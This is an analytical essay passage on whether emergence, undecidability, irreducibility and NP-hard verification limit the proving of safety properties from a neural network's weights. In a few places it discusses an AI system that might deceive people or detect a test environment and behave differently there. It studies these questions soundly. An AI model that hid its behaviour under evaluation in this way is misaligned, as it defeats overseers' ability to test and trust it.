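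Bedau holds that the need for simulation is a fact about the system, so even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection from Wilson and others that a definition based on what people cannot derive can only describe the state of our knowledge. Bedau admits that he knows of no proof that there is no shortcut for predicting the R pentomino's behavior, and he relies on nobody having found one.

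The same property can be weakly emergent in one case and easy to derive in another. An empty grid will clearly never produce a glider, but for most random starting patterns one has to run the game to find out. Running many random patterns also reveals regularities, such as the share that soon produce a glider.

### From single neurons to whole networks

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, concludes that nobody can deduce a language model's abilities from the behaviour of its individual units, which he calls neurons. He argues that although we completely understand the simple arithmetic each neuron does, an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network and not to any one neuron or layer. He adds that networks are nonlinear and highly sensitive to small changes, and that no analytical method gets from what each neuron does to what the network can do, or back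 again. In his view, the only way to find out is therefore to let the process run, as in the Game of Life. He also points out that even in physics, philosophers still dispute whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from the mechanics of molecules.

The fact that no single neuron can recognise a cat is weak evidence that a network's properties can't be deduced from its weights and architecture. Chalmers remarks that if emergence only means having properties that the parts lack, then filing cabinets and decks of cards have many emergent properties. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, compares a neuron to a brick, which gives no shelter although a building does. Even so, an architect can tell from the plans whether a building will give shelter.

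The networks f and g show why Havlík's conclusion does not extend to the complete list of weights. Their hidden units are identical, yet at x = 3 one network returns −1 and the other 3. As Havlík's argument implies, nobody could deduce this difference from the behaviour of the individual hidden units. But it follows in one line of arithmetic from the output weights, which specify how each network combines those units. The negative output is also a property of the whole in his sense, because neither hidden unit ever produces a negative number.

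In one passage Havlík makes the stronger claim that even a detailed description of every neuron's activity would not let anyone deduce, in practice or in principle, how the network generalises. But for any given input, such a description already includes the network's output, because the output units are neurons too. His claim is more plausible for the general ability to recognise cats, although part of the difficulty there is that nobody can define "cat" in terms of pixels. This lack of a bridge law would be just as serious for a network with no nonlinearity.

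As evidence that training is sensitive to small changes, Havlík cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as redrawing all of them. This makes it very hard to predict the trained weights from the training recipe, but someone who already has the trained weights doesn't need to predict them. Nonlinearity alone doesn't prevent analysis either, since f is nonlinear and consists of just three straight pieces. Havlík himself says that a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic.

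Havlík's comparison with the Game of Life also doesn't fully support his argument. He takes it from Bedau, whose definition requires that simulation can derive the property. In Havlík's version, the training run takes the place of the simulation, and abilities appear as the weights gradually change. That again limits what people can predict from the recipe. His claim that no analytical route exists reflects that nobody has found one for large trained models. For a network built from a plan, such as the Breakout player that Goworek and colleagues studied, language models worked out the behaviour of the whole network from its weights without running it.

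The philosophers Havlík cites argue that the derivation of thermodynamics needs some quantities that come only from large-scale experiments. Others have objected to its use of infinite limits. But the molecules of a gas still determine its pressure, and a derivation that needs one measured number is much better than none. Havlík then supposes that deduction fails in the same way between wholes and parts in many other areas, including neural networks, but he needs to show that it fails for neural networks.

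Kim reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. She argues that a network's capacity to make predictions is weakly emergent and that the network's numbers and the rules for combining them fully determine this capacity. She is right that they determine it, but she also takes this to support the further claim that the parts can fully explain it. A record of every multiplication in a forward pass determines the output, yet a person could read the whole record without learning why the network classified a picture as a cat. Kim comes close to granting this when she attributes the "black box" problem to our limited insight into how the numbers translate into meaning.

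### A pattern derived from the training rule

Deriving even one emergent pattern from the rules that its parts follow would show that emergence does not rule out derivation. de Jong, Meigel and Rulands (2025) attempted this in *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks*. They started from gradient descent, the learning rule, and asked whether it would organise the weights into some large-scale structure regardless of the training data.

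In a layer of N units, each unit has a share of the total absolute weight entering the layer and a share of the total leaving it. De Jong and colleagues multiply these two shares to get the unit's connectivity, r. Before training, the weights are random and vary little in size, so each share is about 1/N and each r is about 1/N². They call this the homogeneous state.

Weights that meet at a unit tend to strengthen each other during training. A signal that travels along a path through the network gets multiplied by every weight on the path, so increasing one weight has more effect if the next one is large. From this coupling the team derived an approximate equation for the connectivity of unit j:

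drⱼ/dt ≈ cⱼ rⱼ (1 − √rⱼ) − rⱼ Σ cᵢ √rᵢ (sum over all units i in the layer except j)

Here cⱼ is a growth rate that sums up the influence of the neighbouring layers. The first term makes the unit's connectivity grow towards a maximum of 1, and the second makes the other units in the layer hold it back. Collecting terms gives a simpler form:

drⱼ/dt ≈ rⱼ (cⱼ − Σ cᵢ √rᵢ) (sum over all units in the layer, including j)

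In the homogeneous state the values of √rᵢ add up to 1, so the sum is an average of the growth rates. Units with above-average rates grow, and those with below-average rates shrink. If all the rates are equal, nothing changes, but any small difference between units upsets the balance.

For example, a layer could have two units with made-up growth rates of 1.1 and 0.9. Each unit starts with r = ¼, so √r = ½ and the average rate is 1.0. The stronger unit's connectivity therefore rises at a rate of ¼ × 0.1 = 0.025, and the weaker unit's falls at the same rate. As the stronger unit gains connectivity, the average moves towards 1.1, even further above the weaker unit's rate. Eventually the stronger unit has nearly all the connectivity.

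This competition occurs in every layer. A unit with high connectivity has strong incoming and outgoing weights, so the winning units in neighbouring layers connect to form a channel of strong weights from input to output. Later in training, a further interaction between layers makes the channel alternately wider and narrower from layer to layer.

The team tested the theory on four datasets, including handwritten digits and Californian house prices. They trained 500 networks on each dataset, using ten hidden layers of roughly ten units, and found both the channels and the alternation. The theory also predicts that no channel will form if the starting weights vary widely. As the team increased this variation in another set of networks, the signs of a channel faded.

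The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and a squared-error objective, but the experiments used Adam, a more elaborate learning rule. For most of the analysis, the team kept only networks with above-median accuracy. Networks that scored below 20% had no recognisable channel, which casts some doubt on the claim that the pattern forms regardless of the task. The team expects the theory to extend to other architectures, but it tested only small networks.

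Whether the channels are emergent depends on the definition. They are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because the team derived them without simulating the training run. The team did solve its equation numerically, but the equation tracks only one number per unit. In *Less is Different* (2011), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield defines emergence as behaviour that is novel and robust compared with some reference case. He treats reduction as deduction, usually with the help of bridge laws, and argues that many examples show both emergence and reduction. The channels plausibly meet his definition of emergence, since the starting weights have no channels and training produced them on all four datasets.

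Butterfield's examples come from physics. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), he explains that the new behaviour appears when some quantity goes to a limit, and that a deduction made after taking the limit still counts as reduction. *Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014) objects that because all his examples involve limits, they do not show that emergence and reduction are compatible in other cases. It still accepts his main point, that neither requires or excludes the other.

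De Jong and colleagues suggest that their result matters for AI security because emergent behaviour may lead to unpredictable capabilities, but their own example of emergence was predictable. They could derive it because they had defined a channel exactly in terms of weights, which nobody has done for deception. An auditor with the trained weights could find a channel by simple addition, without any theory of training, but would learn nothing from it about whether the network will deceive anyone.

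### Abilities that appear with scale

Machine-learning researchers usually contrast emergent abilities with scaling laws. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss falls smoothly as a power of the number of weights, the amount of data and the amount of computation, with trends extending over more than six orders of magnitude. Loss is roughly the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). If the exponent for the number of weights were 0.1, for example, a model with ten times as many weights would have about a fifth less loss.

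Havlík reviews the debate that followed. Wei and colleagues (2022) pointed to tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the performance of smaller ones. They also noted that many abilities improve smoothly with size and that some get worse.

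In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that some of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, a model with a per-token accuracy of p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
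| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

On a test with 200 questions, each with a ten-token answer, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 will probably get none right, and one with 0.70 will get about six. A plot of only complete answers therefore stays near zero and then rises steeply. Per-token accuracy follows a smoother curve, which a researcher can extend and raise to the tenth power to predict the rise.

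This explains why some jumps looked unpredictable, but the jumps can still matter because often only a complete answer is useful. A program for breaking into a computer will usually fail if one essential line is wrong, so the steep curve for complete answers may be the one that matters for safety. Havlík similarly argues that changing the metric does not change whether a model has acquired an ability.

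More recent work suggests that not every jump comes from the metric. Du and colleagues (2025) found that on certain tasks, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold, even when the metric is continuous. Scaling laws predict loss, but forecasting an ability also requires knowing its threshold, which is hard to find before any model has crossed it.

A model can also gain an ability with almost no change in its average loss. If one token in every 10,000 is a digit that answers a sum, and a model goes from giving ten digits equal probability to predicting the correct one with certainty, its loss on that token falls by ln 10, or about 2.3, but its average loss falls by only 0.00023. Li and colleagues (2025) reported that large language models also go through grokking, the delayed switch from memorising to generalising. It happened at different times in different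 domains, and often well after the training loss had settled.

Berti and colleagues concluded in a 2025 survey that researchers still don't fully understand how scale and architecture affect when new abilities appear. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. Forecasters can thus estimate a larger model's loss but cannot reliably predict which abilities it will gain.

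### Emergence in a network that is already trained

The machine-learning sense of emergence has little to do with deduction from a finished model's weights. Havlík imagines a world in which developers only used large models. Nobody there would know how small models perform, so nobody could call an ability emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense. Yet the large models could have the same weights as ours, and the same conclusions would follow from them. Unexpected abilities still matter to an auditor in practice, because it is hard to test for an ability that nobody has thought of.

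Weak emergence applies to finished models, but it creates a difficulty only for inputs that nobody knows yet. When the auditor knows the input, the simulation is just a forward pass, which takes a fixed number of steps. Bedau observes that predicting an open system requires knowing in advance everything that will enter it. For a chatbot, that includes every message anyone will ever send it. If the only way to establish a safety property were to run the network on each of those messages, nobody could establish it before release.

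Some properties can be deduced without simulation. We don't have to run g on every number to know that its output is never negative. Nobody has a comparable argument that a large chatbot is honest, but this doesn't prove that its honesty is weakly emergent. A property is weakly emergent only if every possible derivation is a simulation, and nobody has proved that for honesty. The lack of a known shortcut is some evidence of weak emergence, as it is for the R pentomino. The evidence is weaker for large language models, because people have studied the R pentomino for more than half a century and have had much less time to look for shortcuts in these models.

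## Undecidability and computational irreducibility

Nobody has found a shortcut for the R pentomino, but mathematicians have proved that some questions about programs have no general method of solution. The best known is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could always answer this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, the term for any class of yes-or-no questions that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case.

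### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice generalised the result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. For instance, there is no general test for whether a program squares its input.

Undecidability also applies to safety properties. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print a forbidden word. To find out whether a program Q stops, we could write a second program that runs Q, discards its output, and then prints the word. The second program prints the word if and only if Q stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

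The theorem covers only a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, points out that it does not apply to facts about a program's description, such as whether the program has at most 100 states. Some individual programs can also still be checked, since anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" never prints the forbidden word. The theorem also does not rule out a checker that never makes a mistake but sometimes answers "don't know". An auditor could reject every program that such a checker fails to clear, though this would mean rejecting some safe ones.

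### A magnet that runs programs

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, used undecidability to strengthen Anderson's case that the laws of the parts do not yield the behaviour of the whole. They studied the Ising lattice, a simple model of a magnet. It is a flat grid of spins, each either 0 or 1, and each spin interacts only with its four neighbours. The energy of an arrangement is

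H = Σ c(x,y) s(x) s(y) + Σ M(x) s(x),

where s(x) is the spin at position x, c(x,y) is the strength of the interaction between neighbours, and M(x) is the external magnetic field at x. The arrangement with the lowest energy is the ground state. In a periodic lattice the same block of interactions repeats across the whole grid, so a short list of numbers can describe an infinite magnet.

Their proof begins by making the ground state do logic. A simple example is a pair of neighbouring spins a and r with energy a + r − 2ar. The energy is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, so in the ground state r is a copy of a. With three spins, we can use

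E = ab + 2ar + 2br − 2a − 2b − 3r + 3.

This is 0 when r = 0 and both a and b are 1, or when r = 1 and at least one of a and b is 0. Every other combination has a higher energy. So at the lowest energy, r is the NAND of a and b, and NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit. Three spins on a square grid can't all be neighbours, so Gu and colleagues' blocks contain extra spins that pass the values along.

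These blocks can be combined to run a cellular automaton. The Game of Life is two-dimensional, but a single row of cells is enough. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. In the magnet, successive rows of blocks represent successive moments. Some blocks apply the automaton's rule, some copy each cell's state for use in computing the next row, and some let two signals cross. A magnetic field along the top edge sets the starting row. In its ground state, the magnet displays the automaton's entire history from top to bottom. Some automata, including rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so the ground state of such a magnet contains the result of whatever program the top edge encodes.

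A few spins that record a result do not change the average of an infinite magnet. Gu and colleagues therefore replaced the copying blocks with magnifier blocks, which also copy a cell's state but contain a large region where every spin has that state. Suppose these regions hold 9,900 of every 10,000 spins, and that on average over all time a tenth of the automaton's cells are in state 1. The magnetisation, which is the share of spins in state 1, must then lie between 0.099 and 0.109. Larger magnifiers bring it as close as one likes to the automaton's average share of cells in state 1. In automata such as the Game of Life, the result of a computation can determine whether living cells spread without limit, so this average depends on the result. An algorithm that could calculate the magnetisation of every such magnet from its interactions and field would solve the halting problem.

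The correlation length, which describes how the statistical link between two spins fades with distance, is also undecidable, because knowing it would reveal whether all the automaton's cells eventually die. For each of these quantities, there is at least one magnet for which nobody can prove the value. If a proof always existed, a computer could find it by checking all possible proofs in order, and the quantity would be decidable.

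The result requires an infinite lattice and concerns a whole class of magnets, many of which physicists can solve. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that real magnets are finite and that most scientists consider the behaviour of finite systems computable. They reply that physicists understand real magnets through concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. Even someone who simulated every spin on a supercomputer would need these concepts to make sense of the output. This is a good answer for someone who wants to understand magnets in general, but it is less convincing for someone who wants to predict the magnetisation of a single 100-by-100 magnet, because a program that compared every arrangement of its spins would eventually find the ground state.

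### Which variables will matter

An auditor may not even know which large-scale quantities to calculate. In *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026), Palessandro asks whether anyone can list in advance the variables that a future description of a system will need. The paper's model has one visible variable and an infinite sequence of hidden binary variables, g₁, g₂, g₃, …, which never change. At each step, a separate process called the context can choose a hidden variable and copy its value into the visible one. Predicting the visible variable therefore requires a hidden variable such as g₅ only if the context will choose it at some point.

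If the context chooses g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on in order, each will eventually matter. But the context can instead run every possible program in parallel, a few steps at a time, and choose gₙ when program n halts. The full list of variables is still known from the start, and a computer can still calculate what happens at any given step, but no algorithm can tell for every n whether gₙ will ever matter.

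Palessandro also proves that this problem does not arise in finite systems that follow fixed rules. Finitely many states can be grouped in only finitely many ways (ten states in 115,975 ways), so a computer could list every possible large-scale description. The system must also eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a computer could follow it until it repeats and record every variable that mattered. For a large system, this might take more time or memory than is available.

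### What a language model can compute

A single forward pass of a language model has a fixed number of steps and a limited input, so a program could in principle try every possible input, as with the ten-by-ten board. Every precisely stated question about what the pass outputs is therefore decidable, however much computation it takes to answer.

A chatbot repeats the forward pass and adds each new token to its input. If that input is limited to the latest 1,000 tokens and the chatbot always picks the most probable next one, it has finitely many states and must eventually repeat itself. If it picks tokens at random, it still has finitely many states, and a computer could search all the possible transitions between them. Questions about which words it can ever write are therefore decidable in both cases.

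With unlimited external memory, however, a language model could act as part of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (Tachikawa, 2022) describes a Turing machine as a finite program, a finite number of internal states and an infinite memory. The language model could serve as the program and an endlessly growing file as the memory. On each pass, the model would read one symbol from the file and a note of the current internal state, then output the symbol to write, the direction to move in and the next internal state. The table of these responses is finite, so one forward pass can look up the right entry, and the model only has to do this without error.

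With a suitable table, the system can run any program stored in the file. Because the file can vary, undecidability arises even for a single model with fixed weights. No algorithm could determine, for every possible starting file, whether the model will ever write a forbidden word. Real files cannot grow forever, so this is an idealisation, like the infinite magnet.

Whether undecidability matters to someone auditing one model with one starting file is a separate question. Tachikawa distinguishes the claim that no single algorithm works for every system in a class from the claim that, for one particular system, nobody can prove the answer either way. The two usually occur together. An example of the second is a program that checks every possible proof in standard set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the program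 never stops, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that set theory cannot prove this. Researchers have written out a Turing machine of this kind with only 7,910 states. A language model that ran the same search and printed a forbidden word if it found such a proof would almost certainly be safe, but nobody could prove it safe from the usual axioms.

The existence of such cases doesn't show that any given model is one of them. Tachikawa remarks that the broader a class of systems is, the easier it is to find undecidable questions about it. Classical mechanics, for example, includes computers, so undecidability there is unsurprising. "All possible AI systems" is a similarly broad class. A proof that the question is undecidable for the kinds of system that developers train would be much more informative. Developers can also choose a design that makes a proof possible. If a filter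 removes the forbidden word from everything the model writes, the filtered output will never contain it, whatever the model computes.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita tries to extend the impossibility to finite systems. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to be a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself. By his account, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI safety becomes decidable if developers build only finite systems that are guaranteed to stop, because a computer can check such systems exhaustively.

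His reply uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. Such sentences describe objects and the relations between them, and a finite structure is a finite collection of objects with such relations. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run, in which the moments form a sequence, the memory starts in a certain way, each moment follows from the one before by the machine's rules, and the machine stops. If the machine does stop, its run fits into a finite table, so some finite structure makes the sentence true. If it never stops, no finite structure makes the sentence true, so the sentence's negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that could always tell whether a sentence is true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

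Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no general method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. But he accepts that exhaustive search, which may be impractical, can decide the safety of any fixed finite structure. An auditor usually has one network and one computer. Even a claim about every computer with up to 10³⁰ bits of memory covers only finitely many computers. Undecidability can arise only if size is unlimited, and even then particular claims can be easy to prove. For example, a short argument shows that every finite, non-empty list of numbers, however long, has a largest member.

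Gumbau Mezquita argues that an auditor would need a guarantee for systems of all sizes, because a system that rewrites itself might become any size. He proves that for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether modification will change it from safe to unsafe or from unsafe to safe. He wrongly infers that no algorithm can predict whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. His own example is a counterexample. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification removes its answers to every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts this for programs known to be safe is always right. The only difficulty in the example is knowing whether a program was safe before the modification.

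Other rules of modification do support his conclusion. Suppose the modified program must find an input to which the old program answers 1 before it can answer anything. Whether it stays safe then depends on whether such an input exists, which is undecidable even for programs known to answer every input. So no general method exists for certifying that self-modification is safe, but a developer could allow only modifications that come with a proof of safety. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training does not rewrite itself in this sense, although the contents of its memory may change.

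### Systems without shortcuts

A question can be decidable and still take too long to answer in practice. For example, a program can always find the state of an automaton after a million steps by running it for a million steps, but we might want the answer sooner. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if no method of predicting its state is substantially faster than running it. Israeli and Goldenfeld note in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that this definition is somewhat loose, because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of machine. Wolfram also allowed that irreducible systems might have some "superficial" shortcuts, but he did not clearly distinguish these from real ones.

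Irreducibility applies to predictions of the complete state, but people often want to know much less. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler large-scale laws in the 256 automata that have a single row of two-state cells and a rule that depends only on a cell and its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks of N, replaced the 2ᴺ possible states of a block with a smaller set, and searched for a new rule for the blocks. Grouping the cells and then running the new rule for one step had to give the same result as running the old rule for N steps and then grouping. Causal abstraction requires this kind of match under interventions as well.

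Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The resulting patterns look random, but three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row, so every solid run of three or more loses a cell at each end at every step. Suppose we group the cells in threes and count a group as 1 only if all three cells are 1. After three steps, a group is 1 exactly if it and both neighbouring groups were 1 before. This is rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256. We can therefore tell whether the three cells in a group will all be 1 after 1,000 steps, without running the rule, by checking whether the 2,003 cells centred on them are all 1 at the start.

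Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 automata, including some from each of Wolfram's four classes of complexity. They found none for the other 16 (rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetrical variants), and did not know whether this was due to a lack of computing power or a more fundamental reason.

These numbers are less conclusive than they look. Wolfram thought that most of the complex automata were irreducible, but Israeli and Goldenfeld lacked a proof for nearly all of them, including rule 146. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that they knew to be irreducible, because it can run any program. Their simplest description of rule 110 divides each row into blocks of five cells and records only which blocks are 01010. That pattern can appear only in the starting row, so the prediction for every later row is "none". Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call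 this trivial.

They also constructed an automaton in which each cell has two parts, one that follows rule 110 and another that follows rule 128. The automaton as a whole is irreducible, but the second part is easy to predict. An AI system might be like this if a simple mechanism determined whether it would lie, even though nobody could foresee what it would write.

In their longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale, because the large-scale rules become very simple. However, such a description might not answer the particular question an auditor has. For a chatbot, we might be able to predict the average length of its replies but not their honesty.

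### An argument against interpretability

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay on an online forum for AI safety, applied irreducibility to large neural networks by comparing them to living systems. The ecologist Beckage and colleagues had argued that ecosystems are often irreducible because they are complex, because nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, and because organisms create new environments for themselves. The essay predicts that all of this will also be true of advanced AI systems. If so, the most efficient way to find out what such a system will do in an environment is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its internal data will not provide a shortcut.

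According to the essay, coarse models can make reliable predictions, but these will probably be narrow. Fisher's principle, for example, correctly predicts that most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, but little else about them. The essay also argues that the Human Brain Project, a 1.6-billion-dollar attempt to simulate the brain, failed because of irreducibility. One reader replied that the cause might have been mismanagement and hype.

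In the most persuasive reply, a commenter accepts that nobody can predict an advanced AI's exact actions without running it. We can't predict the moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, but if we know roughly how it works, we can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a part of a network that seems to detect whether the system is still in a test environment, and see that the system behaves very differently when they change that part's output. The commenter considers this example unrealistically optimistic, but the argument from irreducibility doesn't rule it out.

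Another reader objected that the argument would prove too much, since people are at least as complex as today's networks, yet we make many useful predictions about them from their goals, habits and knowledge. The author agreed, and replied that the real difficulty is finding out someone's intentions from their brain alone. That is a reasonable worry, but a system could be reducible even if we don't know a bridge law between its internal states and its intentions.

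Another reply criticises the concept of computational irreducibility itself, because some systems are easier to predict than others and dividing them into reducible and irreducible hides these differences. The commenter also notes that the author sometimes asks whether predictions about new environments are likely to hold and sometimes whether they are guaranteed to. Hardly any science outside fundamental physics can give such guarantees, but coarse models work well in unfamiliar conditions in chemistry and much less well in ecology. Nobody knows yet whether the study of neural networks will be more like chemistry or ecology in this respect.

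The author's alternative, running the system, has a drawback when the question is whether the system would deceive people given the chance. The testers must either give it a real chance, which may be dangerous, or fool it into believing that it has one.

### The loop with the surroundings

One commenter defended the essay by arguing that harm may come from the interaction between an AI system and its surroundings, in which case a perfect understanding of the system's internals would not be enough. This argument doesn't depend on the network being hard to analyse.

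The network g, which returns any positive input unchanged, shows this. Suppose that something in its surroundings multiplies each output by a number a and returns the result as the next input, and that any output above 100 is harmful. If the first input is 1 and a = 2, the outputs are 1, 2, 4 and so on, reaching 128 at the eighth. If a = ½, they shrink towards 0. The weights of g are about as easy to understand as weights can be, but nobody can tell from them whether harm will occur, because a is not among them.

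A language model that uses tools works in a similar loop. It writes a command, a computer executes it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Its users also change their requests in response to its earlier answers. Palessandro describes a related idea from the study of evolution, that the possible uses of an object depend on the organism and its environment as well as on the object. Likewise, a string in a model's output is a password only if some computer accepts it. Whether the model can break into that computer therefore depends partly on how someone else configured it, perhaps after the audit.

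The problem here is that the auditor lacks a complete description of the surroundings. That description and the weights would together determine what happens, so this is not a case of undecidability or irreducibility.

The weights can still support conclusions that hold in all surroundings meeting a stated condition. For example, when g's input is positive, its output is never larger than that input, so if a is between 0 and 1, g's outputs can never rise above the first one. Such a proof needs only one fact about the surroundings, which developers can sometimes ensure. The essay recommends limiting the actions available to an AI system, which amounts to building surroundings in which a stays small.

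## The cost of proving a property of a finite network

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000 tokens can receive 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, different full-length inputs. Checking every input would in principle settle any precise question about a single forward pass, but no computer will ever check more than a negligible fraction of them. A useful proof therefore has to cover many inputs at once.

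The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) shows how this can work. We can prove that its output is at most 1 for every number x by going through the on/off patterns of its two hidden units:

| ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | Inputs | f(x) | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 < x ≤ 1 | x | 1 |
| On | On | x > 1 | 2 − x | 1 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

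The last pattern never occurs because no number is both at most 0 and greater than 1, so three short calculations cover infinitely many inputs.

A network with n inputs and hidden units ReLU(x₁), ..., ReLU(xₙ) has the maximum of 2ⁿ activation patterns for n units, because each combination of positive and negative inputs produces a different pattern.

With only one input, a single layer of n units has at most n + 1 patterns, but adding layers brings the exponential growth back. If we double the output weights of f, the result rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. If we feed this output into a second copy of the same network, the final output rises and falls twice over the same range, and each further copy doubles the number of straight pieces. Twenty copies have only 40 hidden units but 2²⁰ pieces, more than a million. A property can still have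 a short proof when there are too many patterns to check one by one. Here, the final output never exceeds 2 because the last copy outputs twice the value of f, which is never more than 1, whatever its input.

### The hardest networks

No known method can quickly verify a property of every ReLU network, and there is good reason to think none exists. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed justification of a "yes". Here the question is whether any input violates the property, and running the network once on such an input confirms a "yes". A question in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other question in NP. Researchers have found thousands of NP-complete questions but no fast method for any of them, and most computer scientists believe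 there isn't one.

Verification is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose a, b and c can each be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and one condition of the puzzle is "a or not b or c". This condition fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. With one such unit for each condition, the network can compute

y₁ = 1 − (sum of the condition units),

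which equals 1 exactly if every condition holds. To exclude fractions, the network also has an output y₂, which adds up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables x. Each of these terms is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive if x lies in between. Proving that no inputs from 0 to 1 give both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution, and puzzles of this kind are NP-complete.

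An annual contest for verification tools includes 100 networks that encode such puzzles, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers know in advance which puzzles have solutions, so they can use these networks to find bugs in the tools.

NP-completeness describes how the work grows in the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to verify. SAT solvers, which are programs for solving logic problems, routinely handle engineering problems with millions of variables, although they fail on some problems with only a few hundred. Trained networks may also be easier than the worst case, since nobody designs them to encode hard problems, but training for accuracy alone gives no reason to expect short proofs. Most computer scientists believe that NP is not closed under complement,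 meaning that some problems have short proofs for every "yes" answer but not for every "no" answer. If they are right, then in any proof system, some safe networks have no short proof of their safety.

How hard a network is to verify depends on its weights as well as on the function they compute. One entry in the competition's problem set comes from Relusplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It looks for units that stay on, or stay off, over the whole range of inputs being checked, and changes the network so that they no longer do.

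Searching for a circuit first doesn't avoid the problem. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, the parts that carry information from one token to another, so 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, sets of heads might form a circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham showed in 2025 that many versions of circuit search are intractable in the worst case. As with verification, this doesn't rule out methods that work on many real networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

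### Bounding the output layer by layer

Most verification tools begin by calculating limits that hold for a whole range of inputs. *Abstract Interpretation-Based Certification of Hyperproperties for High-Stakes Machine Learning Software* (Urban, 2024) gives the example of a toy network that uses six inputs, including an aircraft's speed and weight, to decide whether it should land or go around. Each input lies between −1 and 1. The first hidden unit multiplies them by weights whose absolute values add up to about 4.52, then adds a bias of 1.62. The result lies between −2.90 and 6.14, so after the ReLU the activation lies between 0 and 6.14. Repeating this calculation for every unit, one layer at a time, gives limits on the outputs. If these limits satisfy the requirement, the network satisfies it for every input in the range. If they don't, the network may still be safe, because the limits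 may be wider than necessary.

Interval bound propagation, which computes each unit's range from the ranges of its inputs, often gives bounds wider than the true range because it ignores how the units' values depend on each other. For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 2. Then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that f(x) lies between −2 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1. For f(x) to reach 2, x would have to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second.

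Better tools keep track of x by using straight lines as limits. For any slope α from 0 to 1, ReLU(x − 1) is at least α(x − 1). For x between 0 and 2, it follows that

f(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 1).

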